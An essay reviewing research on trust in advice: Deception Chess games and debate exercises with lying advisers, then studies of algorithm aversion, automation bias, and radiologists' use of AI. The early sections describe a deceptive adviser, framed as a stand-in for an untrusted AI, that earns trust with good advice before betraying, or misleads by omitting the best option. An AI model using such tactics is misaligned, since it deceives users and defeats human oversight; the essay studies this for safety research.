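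### A good record can be part of the deception

Miller and colleagues use a simple game with doors to show when good advice is evidence of good intentions. The player opens two doors, one at a time, and the adviser suggests a door before each choice. One door hides a great prize, worth 10 points in this illustration, another hides a small prize worth 2, and the rest hide nothing. A friendly adviser points to the great prize first. A deceptive adviser that did the same to win trust would give away 10 points to keep the player from winning 2. So a player who finds the great prize can trust the second suggestion. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two types of adviser behave differently, which lets the player tell them apart.

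Now suppose that another door hides a trap, and the player loses 50 points by opening it second. The deceptive adviser benefits from letting the player gain 10 points if the player then loses 50, so it also has reason to point to the great prize first. The player can no longer tell from the good suggestion which type of adviser they have. Chess is closer to this second version, since one blunder can undo twenty good moves.

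The same point can be put in terms of probability. Suppose that one adviser in three is friendly and always gives good advice. After *n* good suggestions, the odds that the adviser is friendly are

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{q^{\,n}}$$

where *q* is the chance that a deceptive adviser's suggestion is good at this stage of the game. If deceptive advisers give good advice half the time, five good suggestions raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If they give only good advice early on, *q* is 1 and the probability stays at 33%. A player who expects the first kind of liar and meets the second will be almost certain about an adviser who is probably lying. (A chatbot that is wrong every time is a different problem, because its record gives it away.)

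Miller and colleagues point out that this strategy is also risky for the liar, because the good moves might leave the player in a strong enough position to win without further help.

### Two games with human liars

In 2023, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested testing whether chess players improve with advice from three experts when two of them are lying. The aim was to learn whether people could use AI systems they don't trust to help make AI safe. Zane, a user of the web forum LessWrong, organised the games and described the first in *Deception Chess* (2023).

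The player faced a computer opponent while three stronger players, one honest and two dishonest, gave advice and argued with each other in a group chat. The player knew the rules but not who was lying. The advisers could not use chess engines, because Zane wanted them to explain their own reasoning. Ideally, the opponent would nearly always beat the player and nearly always lose to the advisers.

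| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, about 800–900 (US Chess Federation scale) | Max, new to chess |
| Computer opponent | Komodo 12, estimated at 1200–1300 on the same scale | Komodo 10, officially 1400 on Chess.com but probably weaker |
| Advisers | Up to about 1500–1600 | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |

By the usual rating formula, Alex playing alone would have had an expected score of about 5% to 15% in the first game. The two liars, Adam and Aphyer, began by suggesting good moves in an opening they knew better than Zane, the honest adviser, did. White's first big mistake came on move 17, when Alex followed Adam's suggestion to push a pawn. Zane had not seen Black's best reply and barely objected.

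On move 21, Zane made a serious mistake by recommending an active queen move. Aphyer also thought it was the best move, but tried to mislead Alex by warning that the queen might get trapped and that Zane was probably plotting against Alex. Alex believed this and chose a quieter move. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the danger Aphyer thought was invented was real, and the warning had accidentally saved the game.

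Nine moves later, Zane suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame. Everyone distrusted the sacrifice, so Alex played something else and won anyway. Alex then estimated a 70% chance that Aphyer was the honest adviser.

Aphyer planned to "be almost entirely honest, build trust, and betray him later". The plan built trust, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before the betrayal. Aphyer thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough. The result clearly illustrates the risk Miller and colleagues had described, but is only weak evidence that Alex could have resisted a well-timed lie.

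Alex had concentrated on judging moves instead of working out who was honest, and found it easier to compare suggestions than to think of good moves. This method helps only if a good move is among the suggestions. Chris Land, a FIDE Master, noted in a discussion of the game that people often miss the best move because they never consider it. A liar can therefore recommend a weak move over even weaker ones and leave out the strong one, without saying anything false.

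In the second game, the decisive mistake came on move 22. Blake, one of the liars, suggested taking a rook with a knight. Conor, the honest adviser, insisted this was a terrible blunder. Max was worried about running out of time, so he took the rook at once and lost his queen on the next move. White gave checkmate 12 moves after the blunder.

Afterwards, Max was sure that Blake had been lying, though he may not have been sure when he took the rook. He had misunderstood the rules and thought there was only one liar. When Zane corrected him, Max named the other liar with 90% confidence. Max had lost even though he could identify both liars at the end, while Alex had won despite trusting the wrong adviser. Knowing who is honest is not enough to choose the right move, particularly when honest advisers also make mistakes.

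Zane organised only these two games. In *Deception chess*, a Chess.com post seeking more advisers, LordWilmgaddark later added that the project had been cancelled.

### A written debate about one position

In *AI debate* (2023), Richard Willis created a shorter exercise that anyone could try. Willis wrote the arguments of imaginary AIs and asked readers which move they would play and whom they believed.

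In the first position, AI A recommended moving Black's queen to c5, and AI B recommended exchanging queens immediately. Each argued for its move and answered the other's objections. A was honest, but three of the five readers who gave a preference chose B's move, including the strongest player, who was rated 2100 by the US Chess Federation. A reader rated roughly 1450 on Chess.com at first agreed with A, then switched because A's long line of moves was impossible to check and seemed deceptive.

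This is weak evidence about deception because the two moves were too similar in strength. Willis acknowledged that Black is better after either one. Willis also supplied the honest arguments, and some were weak. One reader correctly favoured A's move, but partly because it looked like something a computer had found, which is a clue about how Willis made the puzzle.

In the second position, readers could question the AIs. AI C recommended advancing a pawn one square, which an engine rated as about two pawns better for White. AI D recommended advancing it two squares, a blunder that left White about two pawns worse off. One reader asked both AIs about several lines and pretended to be ready to ignore them, to see how they would react. The reader chose D's move, 75% confident that D was honest.

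The reader had asked C many questions, but none about the capture that refuted D's plan, because D's explanation of why the capture failed had seemed convincing. After seeing the answer, the reader thought finding the mistake would have taken at least two more questions. Questions can expose a liar only if they address the flaw in the argument, and someone who doesn't know where the flaw is may just become more confident after asking them.

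### Objections and replies

Zane worried that the first result would not hold with a larger gap in skill, and the second game seemed to support his concern. Max could not follow lines longer than a move or two, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, and Conor found it harder to justify good moves that way. One reader pointed out that both sides can easily appeal to principles when the right move depends on details the player can't see.

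But the second game does not show that the liars harmed Max, because a beginner would probably have lost to that opponent anyway. Another reader suggested a weaker opponent, since losing to someone you would normally beat is much better evidence that the advice did damage.

People also disagreed about Max's confusion over chess notation, which led him to play at least one move that nobody had suggested. Zane considered the confusion and the lack of time flaws in the test. A critic replied that people working with advanced AI will also be confused and rushed, and that honest advisers should prevent such mistakes. Zane conceded that the time limit was part of the design, but argued that people in the real situation would at least know their goal. It seems best to test confusion and dishonest advice separately, because a player who misreads notation can lose even with three honest advisers.

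Several readers proposed making the advisers play out their disagreements, so that a liar would have to find good moves to defend a bad suggestion. Zane wanted to forbid this, because nobody can test a plan for a powerful AI before using it in the real world. But playing out moves is hard to ban without also banning explanations, since an explanation like "if he takes the knight, you win the queen" already plays out part of the game.

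Finally, the liars were human amateurs. Aphyer said that playing the role badly made the game weak evidence about what a superhuman AI could do, and thought that deceiving people might be one of the last skills in which AI surpasses them. A later suggestion was to have language models play every role, with access to chess programs of different strengths. That would produce many games easily, but it would not measure human judgement because no humans would be playing.

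### A trial that could give an answer

One win in two games is compatible with a true winning rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%, even if we ignore the differences between the games. A proper trial would need many more games and at least three groups of players: one with no advisers, one with three honest advisers, and one with an honest adviser and two liars. Comparing the third group with the first would show whether players benefit from listening to such a mix of advisers, and comparing it with the second would show how much harm the lies do. The group with honest advisers is needed because three people with different plans can confuse a player even if nobody is lying.

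The opponent should be about as strong as the player, as Miller and colleagues recommend, so that the results can show whether advice helps or hurts. If players won half their games without advice, a trial would need about 93 games in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. If each game took two and a half hours and involved a player and three advisers, each advised group would require over 900 hours of people's time.

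Researchers should record how much each accepted mistake worsened the player's position, as well as the player's first choice and a label for each suggestion. The usual measures give an excellent score to a player who follows 39 good suggestions and then one that loses the game, because the player relied appropriately 39 times out of 40.

Zane planned a quicker version in *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, with separate positions and anonymous advisers. Each position would need one clearly best move that the advisers could reliably find and the player could not. Most would require positional judgement, because players can often check tactical solutions themselves. This version would produce far more decisions per hour and avoid the small difference between moves that spoiled Willis's first debate. But anonymous advisers cannot build trust across positions, so testing a liar who earns trust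 first would still require players to deal with the same adviser over many moves.

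## Experiments that compare advice from people and from algorithms

People also ignore good advice from other people, as the chess players in Lebanon did. To test for a prejudice against machines, researchers therefore have to compare how people respond to advice from a machine and from a person. Psychologists have done this mostly with forecasts and estimates. Their two best-known papers seem to contradict each other, since one reports that people avoid algorithms and the other that people prefer them.

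### Losing confidence in an algorithm after seeing its mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play business school admissions officers. Participants read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

The researchers split participants into four groups. One made 15 predictions and learned the true results, one saw the model's predictions and the true results, one did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten new applicants, and the choice applied to all ten. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

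The model predicted better than the participants but was far from perfect. Its predictions would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions chose it significantly less often than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat them. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people similarly less willing to choose their own predictions.

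The researchers found the same pattern when people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task on which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. They also found it when people chose between the model and another participant. The largest experiment, with 1,036 people, asked how far off each forecaster would be on average:

| Average error, in ranks | Model | Participant |
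|---|---|---|
| Expected by people who had seen no forecasts | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| Expected by people who had seen both | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Actual error in the forecasts the second group saw | 4.4 | 8.3 |

People who had seen both forecasters judged their own error accurately but overestimated the model's by about half. People with no experience came closer.

Some of the lost confidence was justified. The control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. People who had seen both forecasters expected 16. But the bonus depended on which forecaster was better, so a justified loss of confidence in the model was not enough reason to abandon it. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

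In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let some participants adjust the algorithm's forecasts. These participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm, and they performed better as a result. In all three studies, the preference held even when the researchers severely restricted the adjustments.

Small adjustments can do only limited harm. In the admissions experiment, people's own predictions were off by an average of 4.5 percentiles more than the model's. Someone who could change each of the model's predictions by no more than two percentiles could raise its average error by at most two percentiles.

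### The same advice with a different label

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, kept the advice the same and changed only its description. In one experiment, 202 people estimated the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph, then saw advice of 163 pounds and could revise their estimate. Some read that the advice was the average of other people's estimates, while others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm took an average.

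People gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, and the same happened in two tasks that seem more subjective:

| Task | Weight of advice from people | Weight of advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a person's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting how someone would rate a possible date | 0.26 | 0.38 |

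The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list on judgement and decision-making, to predict the dating result. On average, the academics expected people to give the human advice more weight.

People can prefer advice from algorithms to advice from people and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 participants, the advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that used 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. Logg and colleagues put the ideal weights at 0.5 and 1, so participants underweighted the algorithm's advice by more than the person's.

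Logg and colleagues compared 70 experts who worked in American national security with 301 members of the public. The public gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, while the experts gave little weight to either. With advice from the algorithm, the public's forecasts were more accurate than the experts'.

Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring advice hurt the experts' accuracy, but they measured this on only three events, and the advice put the chance of one event that happened at 12%. Copying the advice exactly would have scored 0.68 on the researchers' scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.50. The results are therefore weak evidence that the experts should have taken the advice, though they are good evidence that the experts resisted it.

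### Why both results can be right

Part of the conflict comes from different definitions of algorithm aversion. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also includes "softer" forms, in which people prefer human judgement without clear evidence about performance. Logg and colleagues tested for a general preference of this kind and found that people preferred algorithms, while Dietvorst and colleagues studied what happens after people see an algorithm perform.

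Much of the difference is explained by whether people had seen the algorithm's mistakes. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments never learned how accurate the advice was. Logg and colleagues also point out that, in the earlier experiments, people who had seen no forecasts either preferred the model or were indifferent. When Logg and colleagues repeated that condition with the airline task, 66% of people chose the algorithm's estimate over their own.

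But people don't always abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. In Shafti and colleagues' experiment on school grades, participants still moved towards the AI's advice after 30 rounds of seeing its errors. They could move partway towards the advice on each case, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to commit to one forecaster.

That difference in format can make the same opinion look like aversion or acceptance. Someone who thinks an algorithm deserves a weight of 0.4 will move 40% of the way towards its advice when revising an estimate. If the same person has to choose between their own estimate and the algorithm's, they will probably choose their own and appear to reject the algorithm completely. The follow-up on adjustable forecasts fits this explanation, because people returned to the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts. However, having to choose does not produce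 aversion by itself, since 66% of people chose the algorithm's airline estimate.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In the airline task, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, while 66% chose it over themselves. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore a preference for one's own judgement. That preference cannot explain all of the aversion, because seeing the model's mistakes also made people less likely to choose it over a stranger.

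Comparisons with human experts are harder to interpret. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people gave more weight to advice from humans, including doctors, than to advice from algorithms. Logg and colleagues reply that it is unclear how much weight a single expert deserves. A patient may prefer a doctor to a computer because they believe the doctor is more accurate.

### Expectations about the task

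People might also prefer whichever source they expect to be good at the task. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* with four tasks and 436 Americans. Participants answered on a sliding scale, saw advice with a picture of either a person or a computer, and could then change their answer. Both kinds of advice came from the same set of earlier human answers, and all participants read that the source was 80% accurate.

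| Task | Answers changed after "human" advice | Answers changed after "AI" advice | Source people expected to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | 46.0% | 52.3% | AI |
| Recognising a city | 48.2% | 54.5% | AI |
| Guessing someone's income level | 41.8% | 47.5% | AI |
| Detecting sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% | Human |

The researchers describe taking advice as two decisions, first whether to use it and then how far to move one's answer. The label affected how often people changed their answers, but among those who switched sides, it made no detectable difference to how they moved. Similarly, an increase of one standard deviation in a person's belief that their source was better at the task than the other raised the odds of using its advice by about 28%, but had almost no effect on how far they moved.

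The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the table suggests. People favoured humans only on the sarcasm task, so something else about that task could have caused the reversal. When the researchers repeated the painting task and described the advice as 65% or 95% accurate, the estimated effect of belief was close to zero in one case and negative in the other.

The label also made no visible difference to 37 dermatologists who judged whether to biopsy a skin lesion. They changed about 30% of their answers with either label, and their accuracy rose from about 68% to 74%. But with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of six percentage points like those in the other tasks.

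### Moving halfway towards the advice

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same two steps in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, an experiment with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions. Participants divided an imaginary pension among 11 investment products, saw a recommendation that they knew came from an AI, and could then change their choices. They could earn a bonus based on how their investments performed in a simulation.

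Half of the participants saw a risky portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and half saw a cautious one from GPT-4o. The researchers had given both of these older OpenAI models identical information. The risky portfolio had an expected return 3.12 percentage points higher than the cautious one, and the two groups' final portfolios differed by 1.22 points, so 39% of the difference in advice carried over into people's decisions. Across the full set of investments, 37% carried over.

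Of the 400 participants, 81% changed their portfolio, and those who did moved about 51% of the way towards the recommendation. Multiplying the two gives an average weight on the advice of 0.41, close to the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found when they pooled studies of advice. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference.

About 27% of people believed their own portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3%. Those who mistakenly believed it moved 14% of the way to the AI's recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. The researchers asked about this belief after the decision, so some people may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

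The experiment had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether people would have followed a person more closely. It also gives no basis for calling their caution under-reliance, because neither recommendation was the correct answer. People took on more or less risk depending on which recommendation they happened to receive, with no detectable difference in return relative to risk.

### When a person knows something the algorithm does not

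Choi and colleagues cite work by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) on people who combine their own forecast with an algorithm's. People gave the algorithm nearly the same weight however informative each forecast was, although a better forecast deserves more weight. This is a particular problem when people have information that the algorithm lacks, because the value of that information can vary greatly from case to case.

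Suppose a shop manager and an algorithm both forecast daily sales. On ordinary days, the algorithm's typical error is 10 sales and the manager's is 20. On some days, a nearby event brings in customers or keeps them away. The manager knows about these events but the algorithm does not, so its typical error rises to 40 while the manager's stays at 20. If their errors are independent and scatter evenly around the truth, giving the algorithm a weight of *w* produces a typical error of

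$$\sqrt{w^2 a^2 + (1-w)^2 s^2}$$

where *a* is the algorithm's typical error and *s* the manager's.

| Typical error | Ordinary day | Day with an event |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 10 | 40 |
| Manager alone | 20 | 20 |
| Weight of 0.5 every day | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| Best weight for that kind of day | 8.9 (weight 0.8) | 17.9 (weight 0.2) |

A manager who always gives the algorithm a weight of 0.5 relies on it too little on ordinary days and too much on days with an event, although the average weight looks reasonable. The manager would do better to copy the algorithm on ordinary days and ignore it on days with an event. Encouraging more trust would not solve the problem, because a weight of 0.8 every day would reduce the error on ordinary days to 8.9 but raise it to 32.2 on days with an event.

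Experiments that compare average responses to human and algorithmic advice would not detect this mistake. Someone with no prejudice for or against algorithms could still make it, because it comes from failing to notice when the algorithm is missing something.

### Self-rated experts and an AI that sometimes gives no advice

If experts tend to discount advice, they might pay more attention to an adviser that offers it less often. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people who each made eight financial decisions. The AI gave about half of the participants advice every time, and gave the others none on two of the first six decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation.

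| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes gave no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two groups' responses to the missing advice differed significantly, though the fall among less confident people could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that people who consider themselves experts tire from repeatedly weighing an AI's opinion against their own, and that giving them fewer recommendations reduces this effort.

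Another explanation is that the selective AI annoyed people less. Each decision had two equally good options. When the selective AI gave no advice, the other AI recommended a good option even if the person had already chosen the other one. These needless contradictions may have made confident participants less receptive. The researchers also told people using the selective AI that it gave advice when this would be beneficial, which could have made its recommendations seem more valuable. In fact, the researchers chose at random when to withhold advice.

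Rejecting the advice was not always a mistake. On the last two decisions, participants who had already chosen one of the two good options saw a recommendation for the other, so switching would not have improved their decision. The acceptance rates are therefore a better measure of willingness to take advice than of appropriate reliance.

The results are consistent with those for the national security experts, but not with those for the stronger chess players in Lebanon. Those players were no less willing than weaker players to follow an adviser they knew was a master.

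### Being seen to take the advice

People may also reject good advice because they worry about how accepting it will look. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) asked 220 people to identify blurred images from 16 categories. After each choice, they saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. They knew the AI was 85% accurate. Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half knew that the researcher would also use the call to review how often they had followed the AI and compare this with the average.

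The bonus depended only on giving the right answer, but people who expected the review switched to the AI's answer less often when it disagreed with them (72% of the time, compared with 79% in the other group). Their final accuracy was lower, at 78.2% compared with 80.9%. The two groups' first answers were about equally accurate, so the difference arose after they saw the recommendations.

Even the group that expected the review followed the AI far more often than people in most advice experiments. Participants' first answers were right only about 47% of the time on average, and they knew how accurate the AI was. Many people seem willing to let a machine correct them when it is clearly much more accurate than they are. Both groups would still have done better by copying the AI every time.

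People who expected the review were more likely to feel uncomfortable about the call (42 people, compared with 27 in the other group). This supports the idea that they worried about their image, but they may have worried about seeming dependent on any help, not just help from AI. Almog could test this by repeating the experiment with the same recommendations labelled as another person's answers.

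## Studies of professionals and automation bias

In most advice experiments, participants only have to weigh the recommendation. A pilot who gets an automated warning is also flying a plane, and may act on the warning without checking the instruments that could confirm it. Pilots may also stop watching the instruments because they expect the system to flag any problem. Psychologists working with NASA in the 1990s studied both habits under the name automation bias.

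### Two kinds of error in simulated cockpits

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots who were used to electronic cockpit displays fly airline-type scenarios. They distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on an automated aid's wrong prompt, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it.

In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment that measured both in 80 undergraduates. Participants used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

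Half of the participants had an aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The researchers had warned participants that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
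| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no alert | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **88.7** | **83.7** |

(The 6.0 follows from Skitka's totals. People without the aid saw no instruction that could mislead them, so they apparently got full credit for those events. In the row for missing alerts, any button press counted as noticing the event.)

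People with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while people without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They still did better overall than people without it, because the aid helped so much with the 88 ordinary events. If people kept reacting to each kind of event in the same way, the aid would have to fail at about one event in five before they did better without it.

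On average, participants estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain why they followed it. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer wrong instructions (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka writes that participants who saw the aid as reliable made fewer errors, but participants were estimating how often it failed, so those who saw it as more reliable seem to have made more errors.

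Some of these errors may reflect a reasonable reluctance to check. Only six of the aid's 94 instructions were wrong, so a participant would have had to check about 16 instructions, on average, to catch one error. However, checking took only a glance at a gauge, and people with the aid did no better at the tracking task than people without it, so any attention they saved did not improve their tracking.

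### Workload and rare failures

Doing several tasks at once seems to be an important part of the problem. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

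After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people using one whose reliability varied. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the system's failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. Rare failures can't fully explain complacency, because some of the constant systems failed often. Varying reliability may keep people alert because they see that the system's recent record is a poor guide to the next ten minutes.

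People may overlook a larger share of a better aid's failures because rare failures make checking less rewarding, but fewer problems can still go unnoticed overall. Suppose one aid misses 6% of problems and its users overlook 41% of those, so about 2.5 problems in 100 go unnoticed. If a better aid misses 1% and its users overlook 90% of those, the rate of omission errors more than doubles, but only 0.9 problems in 100 go unnoticed. The better aid is more dangerous only if the problems it misses are much more serious.

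Skitka's second experiment tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who used the same simulator alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, others that they must, and others that people tend to make errors of omission and commission with such aids. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

Only the lesson about the two kinds of error made a detectable difference. People who received it followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after the standard training and 3.3 after the order to check. The lesson did not reduce errors of omission. Skitka does not compare how often each group followed the right instructions, so the lesson may have made people more reluctant to follow any instruction.

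Adding a second person had no detectable effect on either kind of error. The co-pilots had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve while they watched the instruments, so the study did not test a second person whose only job was to check. Skitka mentions a companion study in which automation bias also persisted among professional pilots in two-person crews.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* goes further, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's experiment is consistent with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since people who had received the lesson still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

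### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The public sample came from nine countries and included only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university. Both groups had to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

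Participants first did five practice trials with feedback and no time limit. They then faced ten scenarios, five easier and five harder, with seven or ten seconds for each. Part of the aircraft was hidden. After giving an answer, they usually received advice and could change it. In a control condition, they heard that their team was unreachable, and they could not change their answer.

The researchers varied three features of the advice independently. It came from either an AI or a human analyst, the adviser either had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested, and the advice was either right or wrong. They measured reliance on the AI only in the easier scenarios, where participants could see enough to check the answer.

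| Easier scenarios with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The public over-relied on the AI more than twice as often as the cadets. Both groups' overall rates understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right, when over-reliance was impossible. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, their statistical model predicted that 18.2% of the public and 8.3% of cadets would switch to the wrong answer.

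Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups also rejected right advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. The evidence for this is much weaker. If the advice was right in about half of the trials, as the design intended, the counts would mean that both groups rejected about 90% of right advice. But they define following advice as switching to it, so their count of rejections probably includes many cases in which people had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. Those cases are not under-reliance, and the published figures do not show how often either group rejected right advice that contradicted their own answers.

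Cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice trials right compared with the public's 52%, which is about what guessing would achieve. Someone who recognises the aircraft has better reason to reject wrong advice than someone who is guessing. The groups still differed after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five trials measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the effect of skill.

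Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may have helped the cadets. The cadets did know more about AI, but in the same statistical model, people with a stronger background in AI were no less likely to follow its wrong advice. The surveys also took place in different years, 2022 for the public and 2025 for the cadets, and ChatGPT was released in between. A fairer test would give the same training to half of a group of cadets and compare them with the rest.

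The cadets took the adviser's description into account. They switched in 8.5% of trials when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested, while the public switched about equally often in both cases. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no clear difference to either group. In this experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so using it was sensible but brought no benefit.

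The design could reveal only errors of commission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Kahn and colleagues also describe a real case in which people rejected a machine's correct output. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

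### Radiologists who follow bad advice and underuse good advice

Experience partly protects radiologists from wrong advice, but not enough. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 40 mammograms looked. An AI suggested a rating for each, and the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

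| Correct ratings | AI's suggestion right | AI's suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted more of the wrong suggestions without doing worse when the suggestions were right. This looks more like a better ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones than a general reluctance to take advice. The figures do not include either group's accuracy without suggestions, so the drops in accuracy combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

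In a larger experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) found a different problem. Giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not, on average, improve their assessments of chest X-rays, whereas giving them contextual information about the patient did. Moehring said in an interview (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*) that more than 225 radiologists took part and that the AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. Most would therefore have been more accurate if they had copied the AI's predictions.

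The radiologists didn't simply ignore the AI, because their assessments moved towards its predictions. Moehring distinguishes two reasons why people might not move far enough. They may be overconfident, meaning that they treat their own information as more accurate than it is. Or they may neglect the AI, meaning that they treat its prediction as less accurate than it is. In simplified form, a person combines the evidence like this:

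$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \log \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + b \log L_{\text{own}} + a \log L_{\text{AI}}$$

Here *p* is the person's final estimate of the chance that the patient has a disease, and *p*₀ is how common the disease is among such patients. Each *L* is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the disease is present than if it is absent. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the weights *a* and *b* should both be 1. Overconfidence makes *b* greater than 1, and neglect makes *a* less than 1.

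Suppose half of the patients have the disease. A radiologist's own reading favours disease by 4 to 1, and the AI's prediction favours its absence by 9 to 1. The combined odds of disease are 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. A radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight (*a* = 0.5) estimates 57%, and one who gives their own reading double its proper weight (*b* = 2) estimates 64%. Both estimates are above 50% when the correct figure is below it, and nobody could tell from the estimates alone which mistake each radiologist had made.

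The two radiologists would give different estimates before seeing the AI's prediction. The neglectful one would correctly estimate an 80% chance of disease, while the overconfident one would estimate 94%. The neglectful radiologist needs to learn how good the AI is, and the overconfident one needs to learn how good their own readings are.

Moehring reports that neglect of the AI explained almost all of the radiologists' failure to respond enough to it. The radiologists had learned from long practice how far to trust their own readings. In a separate experiment with fact-checkers, overconfidence explained most of the failure. When the AI was very confident about a statement, the fact-checkers did worse with its help than it did alone, because they sometimes overrode it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds neglect of the AI, both in its own experiment and in the radiologists' data.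 Both analyses of the radiologists use the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The AI sometimes made radiologists less accurate. According to Moehring, this happened when the AI was uncertain. Neglect of the AI's advice cannot explain this effect. The radiologists seem to have treated the AI's prediction as new evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just examined.

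Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 50% chance of disease. The AI has detected the same shadow and also gives 50%. If the AI has no other information, the radiologist should stay at 50%. But each estimate alone multiplies the odds of disease by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. A radiologist who counts both as independent evidence multiplies the original odds by 81 and arrives at 9:1, a 90% chance. Giving the AI's estimate half weight still produces 75%.

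The same mistake does little harm when the AI is confident and right. If both estimates are close to zero, counting the evidence twice pushes the answer closer to zero, and the decision stays the same. This fits the results, because the AI helped radiologists when it was confident, particularly that the patient did not have the disease.

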